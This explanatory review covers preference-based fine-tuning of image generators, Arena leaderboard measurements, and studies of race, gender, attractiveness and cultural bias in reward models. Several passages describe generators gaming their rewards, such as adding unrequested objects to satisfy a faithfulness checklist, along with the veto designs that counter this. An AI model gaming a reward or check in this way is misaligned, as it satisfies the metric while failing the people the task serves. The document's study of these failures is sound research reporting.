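Arena draws a new pair of models after each vote. Its Bradley–Terry scores place all the models on one scale, so the site can rank two models that voters have rarely compared directly. On June 5, 2026, Arena (2026) ranked 70 models using 5.4 million votes. Normally each pair of images gets one vote, from the person who wrote the prompt.

*Music Arena* (2025), a paper about a similar site for generated music, argues that such scores are more consistent than one-off human tests. It points out that every model goes through the same procedure and is judged by the same pool of voters, who use the models much as they would in ordinary life. The drawback is that nobody controls who votes. Arena's *FAQ* mentions AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but gives no proportions.

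An overall score also depends on what visitors ask for. Arena analysed more than 4 million prompts and found that about 43% were for photorealistic or cinematic images and about 10% were for 3D models or renderings. FLUX.2-dev, one of the generators that Ban and colleagues later fine-tuned, did well on commercial design, art and lettering but worse than its peers on portraits.

Arena removes about 15% of prompts, such as requests for a résumé or a video, because they don't really ask for an image. Removing them raised the scores of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, as one would expect if votes on such prompts are nearly random. A model that wins 60% of meaningful comparisons would win only 58.5% overall if 15% of the votes were random. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) also describes filters for duplicate votes, images that reveal the model's identity, and users with anomalous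 voting patterns.

Even with these filters, scores can change a lot for reasons unrelated to training. Nvidia's two Cosmos3 entries scored 1062 and 1052 in June 2026. In August, Arena switched from running them through an outside hosting service to using the models' native endpoints, and by September one entry scored 1168. That gain of over 100 points is larger than the one Ban and colleagues report from fine-tuning, so a fair test has to run both versions of a model the same way.

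The first voters may also be unrepresentative. In April 2026, *A New Top Banana* (2026) put GPT Image 2's lead on Arena at more than 240 points. Arena then updated the score to reflect its full user base, and by June 5 the lead was 112 points.

### A preference score with checklists

Ban and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram 4, two generators with public weights, using DiffusionNFT, which learns from a group of scored images for each prompt. They trained on 10,000 prompts from Arena's visitors. A language model had first removed image-editing requests, non-English prompts, very short prompts and prompts about obscure names. Training on 100,000 unfiltered prompts instead gave slightly worse results.

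The first part of the reward is a preference model built on Qwen3.6-27B, a vision-language model, and trained on about 5 million Arena votes.

The second part is a checklist for prompt faithfulness. Gemini 3 Pro, another vision-language model, split each prompt into yes/no questions, 18 on average. Some questions depend on others, so if a prompt specifies a symmetrical mandala and the image contains no mandala, the question about symmetry automatically counts as "no". During training, Qwen3.6-27B answers the remaining questions for each image, and the score is the share of "yes" answers.

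A generator can do well on such a checklist by adding things. Ban and colleagues give the example of a prompt for toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. A model trained on the first two parts of the reward also put a solid toy horse on the table. The third part therefore checks that the picture contains nothing unwanted.

That check makes sense only if the person wanted exactly what they described. "Top down pixel trader space ship with no background" leaves little room for additions, while "cat in red moccasins" leaves more. A language model labelled 3,140 of the training prompts strict, 4,443 neutral and 2,405 open, and the third reward applies only to the strict ones. Two of the researchers labelled 400 other prompts by hand and agreed with the model on whether a prompt was strict in 89.5% of cases.

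The program standardises each score by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation, then adds them with equal weight:

$$R = z_{\text{preference}} + z_{\text{faithfulness}} + g\,z_{\text{constraints}}$$

where $g$ is 1 for a strict prompt and 0 for any other.

### Vetoes and averaging

After training FLUX.2-dev on these rewards, Ban and colleagues examined 205 of its failures and found two recurring faults. The generator added unrequested, garbled writing, such as strings of letters on a napkin. It also drifted towards photorealism. When prompted for a picture in the style of Elsa Beskow's storybook illustrations, it produced something close to a photograph, though the base model had kept the style. The large share of photorealistic prompts on Arena may have contributed to this, since photorealistic images often win in the votes used to train the reward model.

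They then trained a second version with detectors for both faults. Qwen3.6-27B checks each image for garbled text. When the prompt specifies a non-photographic style, it also compares the new image with the base model's and picks the more photorealistic one. If either detector finds a fault, the program replaces the preference score with

$$\min(z_{\text{preference}},\,0)$$

If an image with meaningless lettering scores 1.5 on preference and 0.5 on faithfulness, and the prompt isn't strict, its total falls from 2.0 to 0.5. An image with the same fault whose preference score is already below average keeps that score. Images get no bonus for avoiding the fault, so the generator can't raise its reward just by satisfying the detectors.

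The versions with and without vetoes turned out to fail on different prompts. Out of 1,000 test prompts, the version without vetoes clearly lost to the base model on 204 and the version with vetoes on 234, but only 92 of these were the same. Ban and colleagues therefore averaged the changes that the two training runs had made to the weights:

$$\Delta W = \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta W_{\text{without vetoes}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta W_{\text{with vetoes}}$$

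### What each part contributed

Ban and colleagues tested these choices with model judges instead of people. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared each fine-tuned model's image with the base model's for the 1,000 test prompts, which also came from Arena's visitors. They showed it every pair in both orders and counted a split verdict as half a win. GPT-5.4 then judged the same models, using instructions from *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models.

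They also trained every version with PickScore, the 2023 reward model based on Pick-a-Pic users' choices, instead of Arena's reward model. The table gives percentage win rates against the original FLUX.2-dev.

| Training reward | Arena model, judged by Gemini | Arena model, judged by GPT-5.4 | PickScore, judged by Gemini | PickScore, judged by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7 | 41.7 | 46.1 | 51.7 |
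| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9 | 55.7 | 57.7 | 53.7 |
| With constraints on strict prompts | 64.2 | 56.1 | 58.1 | 61.1 |
| With constraints and vetoes | 63.5 | 56.7 | 57.1 | 58.5 |
| Average of the last two | 66.0 | 57.2 | 62.6 | 62.3 |

Training on the Arena reward model alone produced a generator that Gemini rated about equal to the base model and GPT-5.4 rated worse. This is because, according to Gemini's separate verdicts, the images stayed at least as attractive as the base model's but followed the prompt less closely as training went on. Training on faithfulness alone did worse, at about 37% with either judge. The multi-reward recipe released with DiffusionNFT also did worse, at 29% with Gemini and 40% with GPT-5.4.

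Training with the Arena reward model as the only preference signal, without checklists, hurt Ideogram 4 more. The trained model won 26.6% of comparisons with its base model when Gemini was the judge and 28.5% when GPT-5.4 was. This was despite an extra reward for spelling requested text correctly, which Ban and colleagues used in all their Ideogram experiments because fine-tuning damaged the model's lettering. Adding the faithfulness checklist and the constraints on strict prompts raised the win rates to 55.3% and 62.3%. Ban and colleagues saw no clear reward hacking in that version, so they didn't train one with vetoes.

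The method of combining the rewards mattered about as much as the choice of rewards. The next table gives Gemini's win rates for other ways of using the same rewards on FLUX.2-dev.

| Alternative | Arena model: alternative | Arena model: chosen method | PickScore: alternative | PickScore: chosen method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints on every prompt | 60.5 | 64.2 | 52.0 | 58.1 |
| Vetoes on every prompt | 55.9 | 63.5 | 57.0 | 57.1 |
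| Extra reward for avoiding faults | 52.6 | 63.5 | 41.9 | 57.1 |
| Average of two versions from one run | 64.4 | 66.0 | 56.1 | 62.6 |

Replacing the veto with a reward for avoiding faults did the most harm, with either preference model. The evidence for the other choices is less consistent. With PickScore, for example, limiting the vetoes to relevant prompts made no difference in Gemini's evaluation, and with the Arena model, averaging two different recipes beat averaging within one run by only 1.6 points. The choice of prompts alone gives each figure a margin of error of about 2.5 points. Ban and colleagues ran each experiment once, so the effect of chance during training is unknown.

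They also reported the best of five checkpoints from each run, chosen on the same 1,000 prompts, which inflates the win rates a little. On 791 prompts from Hu and colleagues' benchmark, which were not used to choose checkpoints, the averaged model won 60.1%. Ban and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to simpler prompts, but the checkpoint selection could explain part of the difference.

### Whether more votes help

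To see how the number of votes affects the result, Ban and colleagues saved the Arena reward model at several points during training and used each copy to fine-tune FLUX.2-dev. With Gemini as the judge, the win rate was 53.7% after 10,000 preference pairs, 60.7% after 100,000, 61.1% after 500,000 and 64.2% after all of them. The first tenfold increase in pairs raised the win rate by 7 points, twice the 3.5 points gained from the next fiftyfold increase. That 3.5-point gain is about the same as the margin of error on such a difference.

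Comparison with PickScore is a harder test of the value of Arena's votes. PickScore learned from roughly a tenth as many comparisons, made in 2023 between much weaker generators, and uses a far smaller network. Gemini still preferred the averaged model trained with Arena's votes, at 66.0% against 62.6%. GPT-5.4 preferred the one trained with PickScore, at 62.3% against 57.2%, a gap too large for the choice of prompts to explain. At least for FLUX.2-dev, then, whether millions of recent votes make a better reward depends on which model judges the images.

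The number of training prompts seems to matter even less. With PickScore and only 1,000 prompts, the averaged model won 61.5% of Gemini's comparisons, almost as many as with 10,000. Ban and colleagues are releasing the 1,000-prompt set.

### The live scores

Ban and colleagues then entered their models in Arena's blind votes, which compared them with the site's regular models on visitors' own requests. The win rates below are calculated from the differences in score.

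| Model | Arena score | Expected win rate against base model |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev, base model | 1132.8 ± 14 | – |
| FLUX.2-dev, three rewards, no vetoes | 1190.3 | 58% |
| FLUX.2-dev, averaged model | 1202 ± 13 | 60% |
| Ideogram 4, base model | 1204 ± 4 | – |
| Ideogram 4, three rewards plus spelling | 1224 ± 13 | 53% |

The 69-point gain over FLUX.2-dev is a solid measurement. The team ran its own copy of the base model with the same settings as the fine-tuned ones, so differences in hosting can't explain the gain. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) advertised a 79-point gain over the company's previous image model, so fine-tuning an existing generator gained nearly as much as a new commercial release.

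The gain might be somewhat smaller against the version other people use. On the June board, the entry that appears to be FLUX.2-dev scored 1150 ± 5, about 17 points above the team's own copy. Measured against that entry, the improvement is 52 points, or a 57% win rate. Most of the gain came from the three rewards. The vetoes and averaging together added 12 points, well within the margin of error.

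The Ideogram 4 result is much weaker. The intervals are 1200 to 1208 and about 1211 to 1237, so they nearly overlap. If the errors are independent, the true gain is between about 6 and 33 points, or a win rate of 51% to 55%. The base score also comes from the public entry rather than from a copy the team ran. A hosting difference like the one for FLUX.2-dev could account for almost all of the gain, but it could equally have hidden a larger gain.

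Ban and colleagues don't report how many votes the fine-tuned models received. Entries with about 3,000 votes on the June board had margins of error of 10 points, so a margin of 13 suggests somewhat under 2,000 votes. Most of those votes compared the models with other companies' generators. The 60% win rate is the Bradley–Terry model's prediction for a direct contest with the base model.

Their Ideogram 4 led the open models as of September 4 but soon lost the lead. A later leaderboard shows an Alibaba model with a research licence at 1227 ± 6, and by November 29 Arena (2026) listed Qwen-Image-2.1 as the best open model for art prompts. The changelog has no entry for either fine-tuned model up to October 26, so outsiders can't easily tell whether their scores held as votes accumulated.

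### Which reward model the live versions used

Whether these votes came from outside evaluators depends on which preference model trained the live versions, which Ban and colleagues don't state directly. For FLUX.2-dev, the appendix suggests it was the Arena reward model. It labels example images from the version without vetoes "champion (as served)", and the formula for averaging the Arena-trained versions uses the same name for one of its terms.

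There is no such clue to which version of Ideogram 4 was entered. The version trained with the Arena model did better than the PickScore version with both judges, so it would have been the natural one to enter. However, the live win rate of 53% is closer to the judges' figures for the PickScore version (53.7% and 52.5%) than to those for the Arena version (55.3% and 62.3%). This is at best a weak hint that the PickScore version was entered, because model judges can differ greatly from people.

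If all the live versions used the Arena reward model, the comparison is as follows.

| Fine-tuned model | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 | Live vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev, three rewards | 64.2% | 56.1% | 58% |
| FLUX.2-dev, averaged | 66.0% | 57.2% | 60% |
| Ideogram 4, three rewards plus spelling | 55.3% | 62.3% | 53% |

Both judges matched the direction of the public vote each time. GPT-5.4 was closer to the voters on FLUX.2-dev, and Gemini was closer on Ideogram 4, where GPT-5.4 overestimated the win rate by nearly ten points. Gemini's overestimate for FLUX.2-dev isn't surprising, since Gemini-family models wrote the checklists used in training and the judging instructions put prompt faithfulness first. The judges also saw filtered prompts, while the live voters wrote whatever prompts they liked.

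### How independent the voters were

The votes used to train the Arena reward model end on June 7, 2026, before the fine-tuned models could have gone live, so no vote was used in both training and testing. But both sets of votes and the training prompts came from Arena's visitors. At least for FLUX.2-dev, the live score therefore mainly shows that a generator can learn what those visitors like and satisfy them on new prompts. According to the judges, training on the reward model alone didn't achieve this.

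The PickScore versions suggest that the recipe doesn't depend on Arena's voters. Their preference signal came from people who used a different website three years earlier, and both judges favoured the averaged version over the base model in about 62% of comparisons. Ban and colleagues don't report a live Arena score for that version, which would show how Arena's voters rate a generator trained on other people's choices.

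Arena also has a financial stake in finding that its votes improve models, because it sells evaluations based on human feedback to AI developers. Blind voting stops voters from favouring the company's own entries, but it doesn't affect which entries and scores the company publishes.

Tuning a model to arena voters has caused problems before. In April 2025, Meta entered Arena with a version of its Llama 4 language model customised for human preference. Arena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and changed its own policies (statement quoted in Willison, 2025). Ban and colleagues, by contrast, were open about their training.

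The base models may already have had some preference training. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most open-weight models on Arena's board have had some form of it. The 69 points may therefore measure what another round adds, and the effect of a first round could be larger or smaller.

### Evidence from other boards

The gain could be tested with different voters on a second public site, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, which also ranks generators from blind votes on two images made for the same prompt. If an Arena-trained generator and its base model were entered there together and run in the same way, the voters would be people whose votes weren't used in the training, except for any who had also used Arena.

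Existing scores on the two sites can't replace that test. Artificial Analysis at one point ranked a Cosmos3 model as its best open generator, with a score of 1230, while Arena's June board ranked Ideogram 4 first and both Cosmos3 entries about 140 to 150 points lower. Different voters, the hosting problem on Arena, or a difference in which models each site included could explain this. Scores on one site aren't comparable over time either. GPT Image 2 scored 1339 on Artificial Analysis and 1171 on a later version of the same board, where it was still third.

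Company announcements don't separate the effect of preference training from the effects of other changes. Microsoft AI reports that MAI-Image-2.6 improved in every Arena category, including by 91 points in text rendering, but a new release can differ from the old one in training data, architecture and size as well as in any human feedback. Measuring the effect of the feedback requires two models that are otherwise the same, as Ban and colleagues had for FLUX.2-dev.

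## Differences between groups of people and bias in reward models

Ban and colleagues' results show that a generator can learn what Arena's visitors like. Whether other people would like the same images depends on how much tastes differ between groups. Raters' choices can also teach a reward model to favour pictures of certain kinds of people, even though nobody asked the raters which kinds they prefer.

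### Annotators on three continents

*Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Hall, Bell and colleagues, 2024) compared how 20 people in Africa, 17 in Europe and 23 in Southeast Asia judged images of six everyday things, such as cars, cooking pots and plates of food. Some of the images were real photographs from the three regions, and two generators of the time made the rest from prompts such as "car in Africa".

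The annotators gave more than 65,000 sets of answers in two tasks. In one, they saw a reference image and two others, and chose which of the two was more similar to the reference and which was more appealing. In the other, they saw a single image and selected the geographic regions that its object and background could have come from. One person from each region judged each item.

Hall and colleagues found that annotators in different regions agreed less often about appeal than about similarity, though they give the agreement rates only in charts. Annotators tended to agree when one image was clearly worse and to disagree when both were good, so differences in taste may matter more now that most generated images look good. However, each region supplied only one answer per item, so the results can't show whether the disagreements reflect regional or individual tastes. Two Nigerians might disagree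 about an image as often as a Nigerian and a Filipino would.

The results on stereotypes are more reliable because they average over many images. People were more likely than outsiders to say that real photographs of their own region were representative. Outsiders more often accepted exaggerated images, such as run-down rural scenes for Africa. One European annotator said they recognised Africa by houses that "were not developed".

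An automatic score based on CLIP, which measured how well an image matched the name of a region, had a similar weakness. The score was up to 5 points higher for generated images of Africa and Southeast Asia than for real photographs, and many of the generated images were strongly stereotyped. Fine-tuning on such a score, or on outsiders' ratings, could therefore make stereotypes more common.

### Public spaces in Montreal

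Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *LIVS*, fine-tuned a generator on the preferences of people in one city, Montreal. They worked for two years with 30 community organisations there, including a women's centre, an LGBTQ+ centre and a Congolese community centre. Workshop participants came up with 634 ideas about what makes a public space inclusive and reduced them to six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity.

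Eighteen participants then compared pairs of SDXL images of places such as parks and streets. Each comparison listed three of the six criteria, chosen at random. For at least one of these criteria, the participant moved a slider towards the better image or left it in the middle. This gave 35,510 comparisons for training.

Mushkani and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which needs a single winner per pair, so they took a majority vote across the criteria. If a participant found one image more comfortable and more inviting but less accessible, that image counted as the winner. The vote could therefore hide the conflicts between criteria that the study was meant to record.

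Participants then compared the fine-tuned model with the original SDXL on new prompts. Out of 2,200 comparisons, they preferred the fine-tuned model in about 700, preferred the original in 300 and were neutral in 1,100 (these rounded counts add up to 2,100). The fine-tuned model won 70% of the comparisons in which participants had a preference. Counting each neutral rating as half a win lowers this to about 60%.

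Most of these judges had probably rated training images too, since they came from the study's own participants. It is unclear from the description whether they knew which model had made each image, or how many people judged each pair. Two participants who joined after the main workshops showed no clear preference for either model. Mushkani and colleagues suggest that these two had been less involved in the discussions that shaped the criteria. The result would also make sense if the gain were limited to people whose tastes the model had learned, but two people are too few to tell.

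The fine-tuned model improved most on comfort and invitingness, which had the most training ratings. Neutral ratings were more common for inclusivity and diversity. The annotation guide told participants to judge the space and ignore any people in it, which may have made diversity particularly hard to judge.

The images had clearer paths and more seating, but ramps, tactile paving and multilingual signs appeared inconsistently. When prompted for a shopping mall with ramps, a version trained only on the accessibility ratings added more stairs. A generator can't easily learn to draw a ramp from preference ratings if few of the compared images contain a good one.

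Participants with mobility difficulties generally gave SDXL's images lower scores for accessibility and safety. Some of them also favoured the fine-tuned model more strongly, although one participant with a disability had a weaker preference for it. No single trait explained people's choices. Mushkani and colleagues also chart scores for combinations of disability and ethnicity, but with 18 annotators, each combination can contain only a few people, so these scores may reflect individuals as much as groups.

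### How optimisation changes race and gender

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested how raising a reward model's score changes the people in an image. They didn't fine-tune the generators. Instead, they kept three one-step generators fixed and repeatedly adjusted the starting noise $\epsilon$:

$$\epsilon_{\text{new}} = \epsilon + \eta\,\nabla_\epsilon\left[K(\epsilon) + \lambda\, R\big(G(\epsilon,c),c\big)\right]$$

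Here $G$ is the generator, $c$ the prompt, $R$ the reward model and $\eta$ the step size. $K$ discourages unusual noise. A positive $\lambda$ raises the reward and a negative one lowers it.

To study race, they used prompts that didn't mention it, such as "a photo of a doctor working at the hospital". They first searched for starting noise that produced a person of a particular race and gender, then optimised the image. A program classified the people by comparing each image with photographs of real people who had reported their own race and gender.

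Of the images that had shown non-White people, the program classified 89.2% as White after optimisation with a version of HPS, 76.1% after optimisation with ImageReward and 36.2% after optimisation with CLIP. Images of White people overwhelmingly stayed White. ImageReward also turned more than 39% of the images classified as female into images classified as male.

Some of this change could have come from the starting noise. The researchers had to search for noise that produced these people, so changing it in any direction might have returned the generator to its usual output. But when they lowered the reward instead of raising it, the non-White people in the images mostly remained non-White, so the reward models seem to have caused at least part of the shift. The exact rates are less certain, because the classifier itself relied on CLIP and no people labelled the images.

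A separate test on existing images supports this explanation. Abdel Magid and colleagues used reward models to score sets of images that differed mainly in the person's race and gender. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked images of White people highest, even for unflattering prompts with words such as "dishonest". For prompts about occupations, the reward models tended to give higher scores to images of the gender that holds most of those jobs in the United States.

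To study sexualisation, the researchers used prompts that specified race and gender, such as "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone". Optimising for PickScore raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe for work by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 points for men. The increase in exposed skin was 2.3 times as large for women. PickScore was trained on people's choices between images they had requested for themselves, which may have contributed, but the study didn't test this.

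### Attractive faces

In October 2026, *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* reported a study of 47 people recruited through Prolific. Each person ranked 20 sets of four faces, either by image quality or by aesthetic preference. The researchers told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Participants then rated how attractive they found each face, from 0 to 100.

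The researchers compared only the two real photographs in each set, to keep differences in image quality from explaining the result. Participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, whether they were asked to rank by quality (p = 0.0018) or by aesthetics (p = 0.0006). The effect was weaker for quality (p = 0.028 for the difference). Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so their rankings may have influenced those ratings.

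The researchers used these choices to simulate a leaderboard. When they selected pairs in which the AI-generated face was much more attractive (an average of 67.9 against 34.1), generated faces led real photographs by 124 points, equivalent to a win rate of 67%. When they selected pairs in which the real face was somewhat more attractive (63.5 against 53.7), real photographs led by 12 points.

This shows that attractiveness can outweigh realism, but it doesn't show that any public leaderboard is wrong by 124 points. The researchers chose the pairs for their differences in attractiveness, and they describe the result as a potential vulnerability. Many prompts on a real leaderboard don't ask for a face.

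The same preference appears in reward models. The researchers altered 40 facial attributes one at a time in 100 photographs and measured how closely each model's score followed the strength of the edit. The table gives the correlations for the attribute "attractive".

| Reward model | Correlation with attractiveness |
|---|---|
| HPS v2.1 | 0.68 |
| PickScore | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 |
| MPS | 0.49 |
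| ImageReward | 0.30 |

For every model except ImageReward, attractiveness had the strongest correlation of all 40 attributes. The instructions for ImageReward's raters emphasised prompt faithfulness, fidelity and harmlessness, which may explain the difference. The edits could have changed other things in the images, but HPSv3's scores also had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness on unedited photographs.

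Choosing an attractive face is reasonable when people are asked which image they like, but it becomes a problem when a leaderboard treats the vote as a measure of image quality, or when the user wants an ordinary face. For the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", the researchers optimised the starting noise with HPS v2.1 and scored the images' attractiveness from 0 to 1 with a predictive model. The average score rose from 0.15 to 0.87 for one generator and from 0.49 to 0.69 for another, so a higher reward made the images less faithful to the prompt.

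Fine-tuning one generator with AlignProp and another with DRaFT had a similar effect, making their faces more attractive, younger and more often female. In the DRaFT test, many non-White faces also became White.

The researchers tried to correct the scores afterwards with

$$\hat S = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1$$

where $S$ is the original score and $A$ is the face's predicted attractiveness. They fitted $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ to make the corrected score as independent of attractiveness as possible without changing it more than necessary. For images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3's score fell from 0.33 to 0.09. No one compared images selected or trained with the corrected scores, so it isn't known whether people would find them better.

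### Gender and ethnicity in video

Reward models trained on images can also change who appears in videos. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one video generator separately with each of three image reward models. Their test prompts described a person doing one of 42 activities, such as baking or fishing. The prompts for measuring gender named an ethnicity but no gender, as in "An East Asian person is baking cookies". The generator made ten videos for each prompt.

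Three vision-language models identified the person's gender and ethnicity in 16 frames of each video. Human annotators checked 400 videos, and the models' answers correlated with theirs at 0.89 for gender and 0.73 for ethnicity. Cai and colleagues measured gender balance as the number of men minus the number of women, divided by the total. The table converts their averages into the share of men.

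| Video generator | Gender score | Share of men |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.80 | 90% |
| Trained with HPS v2.0 | 0.91 | 96% |
| Trained with HPS v2.1 | 0.23 | 61% |
| Trained with PickScore | 0.37 | 69% |

Preference training increased the imbalance with one reward model and greatly reduced it with the other two. These changes match the reward models' biases. When Cai and colleagues had them score images of men and women doing the same things, HPS v2.0 strongly favoured men, while HPS v2.1 and PickScore slightly favoured women.

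The published ethnicity scores can mislead because the baseline changes from model to model. It appears to be an equal split among only the groups that appeared in each model's videos. Reversing this calculation gives White people a share of about 89% of the base model's videos when the prompt named no ethnicity, compared with 87% after training with HPS v2.0, 93% with HPS v2.1 and 88% with PickScore. The White share changed far less than the gender balance did.

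Cai and colleagues also showed that developers can choose the direction of the change. They trained one reward model on preference pairs in which the image of a man always won, and another on pairs in which the image of a woman always won. Fine-tuning with the first model raised the share of men to 98%, and with the second lowered it to 65%. These preferences were artificial, and the study didn't ask people which videos they liked.

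Different reward models can bias generators in different directions. In Abdel Magid and colleagues' test, ImageReward often turned women into men. HPS v2.1 made men less common in video, and in the study of attractiveness it turned far more male faces female than the reverse. Even two versions of HPS v2 had opposite effects on the same video generator. Developers therefore have to test each reward model together with the generator they use it on.

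### One average preference or several

Most reward models learn a single average preference. The main argument for this is that it uses all the available ratings. Suppose one group, 70% of people, prefers one image, and a second group, the other 30%, prefers another. A single model that picks the majority's favourite pleases 70% of people. Separate models could please everyone, but each has fewer ratings to learn from. If each predicted its own group's choice only 65% of the time, together they would please 65% of people, fewer than the single model.

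Groups also share many preferences. Almost nobody wants a hand with six fingers, so separate reward models for each group can only add errors on such images. A public generator also often has no information about the person typing the prompt, so it needs a reasonable default.

Group labels are an imperfect guide to taste. No single trait explained the choices in Montreal, and Hall and colleagues found that people could fail to recognise a cooking pot in a photograph taken by someone from their own region. Training a model for each group also requires someone to decide who belongs to the group and who speaks for it.

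The case for several models is strongest when a minority has knowledge that the majority lacks. Most voters wouldn't notice that an image shows a braille display incorrectly, but a blind person who uses one would know. If a few such people vote alongside thousands of others, a single average score will barely reflect their judgement. Hall and colleagues advise against reducing annotations to a majority vote because doing so can hide real disagreement.

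Training separate models for different groups doesn't automatically remove bias. A model trained for people who like attractive faces may favour them even more strongly than the average model does. Whether they use one model or several, developers still have to decide if optimisation should change a person's race when the prompt doesn't ask for it, and they may need to correct such changes.

### Scorers for particular communities

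*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes models for three disability communities: people with vision impairments in Kenya, people of short stature in Kenya, and people of short stature in the United States. In each community, a designated lead worked with members to assemble 400 photographs showing how they wanted others to see them. The Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments, for example, wanted images of blind students in education and careers.

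The researchers took 100 descriptions from each collection and had three generators make an image for each. Each community's lead rated the images from 1 to 5, and the researchers fine-tuned a vision-language model on these ratings to make a Community Scorer. They aimed for about 300 ratings per community, far fewer than general reward models use.

For the test, the same leads rated 90 to 120 images made from new prompts. The table compares each model's ranking of the images with the lead's, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. LLaVAScore uses a general vision-language model to judge how well an image matches its prompt.

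| Model | Vision impairments, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Short stature, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Same model before fine-tuning | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| LLaVAScore | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| HPS v2 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.17 |

Fine-tuning on the ratings clearly improved the model. The lead over LLaVAScore is less certain, because none of the three differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

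The researchers also used the scorers to filter images, which requires no change to the generator. The models without fine-tuning let through 95% to 100% of the images that leads had rated 1 or 2, while the Community Scorers let through 20% to 50%. However, the Community Scorers kept only 69% to 90% of the images rated 4 or 5.

However, the leads who judged the test images had also supplied the training ratings, so the test shows only that a scorer can predict one person's ratings on new prompts. Although the leads had consulted their communities, the researchers didn't check whether other members would give the images similar ratings. They also removed images with deformed bodies before the leads saw them, so the scorers may miss the most offensive failures.

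### Reward models that take culture into account

Chang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling*, trained one reward model for prompts about ten countries, including India, Iran, Brazil and Poland. The model is meant to check images for details that people expect but don't ask for. A prompt for a Hindu wedding may not mention a sacred fire, but an image without one can look wrong.

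The model starts from Phi-3.5-vision, a vision-language model with 4.2 billion parameters. Every input begins with the same instruction to check details such as family roles, greetings, etiquette, religious practices and festivals. In an ordinary reward model, small visual details can be lost as image information passes through many layers. Chang and Chen therefore added a cross-attention layer that lets the final summary draw on the early image features again before the model calculates a score. They trained the model with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

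The data came from CulturalFrames, a benchmark of human ratings of how well images fit a cultural context. Chang and Chen report that their model picked the preferred image in 83.5% of pairs, compared with 76.8% for VQAScore, an automatic measure of prompt faithfulness, and 72.5% for GPT-4o. They had first removed the roughly 9% of pairs with the smallest differences in human ratings, which made the test easier. They split the remaining 3,323 pairs into training, validation and test sets, with about 500 for testing.

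This shows that the model can predict people's cultural judgements on images similar to its training images. Chang and Chen suggest using it to fine-tune generators, but their accuracy test doesn't show whether people in these countries would prefer the resulting images. The model also gives one score per image, so it still averages over differences between people in the same country.

### Models fitted to one person's taste

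A personal reward model avoids group labels by learning from an individual's own choices. Training a complete network for each person would require far too many ratings. One possible design shares most of the network and learns only a few weights for each user:

$$r_u(c,x) = \sum_k w_{u,k}\, f_k(c,x)$$

The features $f_k$ might describe an image's realism, colour or faithfulness to the prompt, and $w_{u,k}$ is how much user $u$ values feature $k$. Two people can then rank the same images differently even though the program uses the same features for both. The method would fail if a person cared about something the shared features left out, such as whether a wheelchair would fit through a doorway.

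The amount of data required may be manageable. Pick-a-Pic's users averaged about 133 training comparisons each, and the Community Scorers improved with a few hundred ratings. But people who try a generator only once or twice would supply too few choices. A model trained on someone's past choices might also keep giving them the same kind of image after their taste had changed.

Mushkani and colleagues propose adding small personalised layers to a shared generator, but leave this for future work. A convincing test would show people unlabelled images from their own model, from the average model and from a model fitted to someone else. The comparison with someone else's model matters because extra training might improve the images regardless of whose taste it was based on. The community and cultural studies didn't include such a test either, so they provide no evidence that users would prefer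 a model fitted to them.
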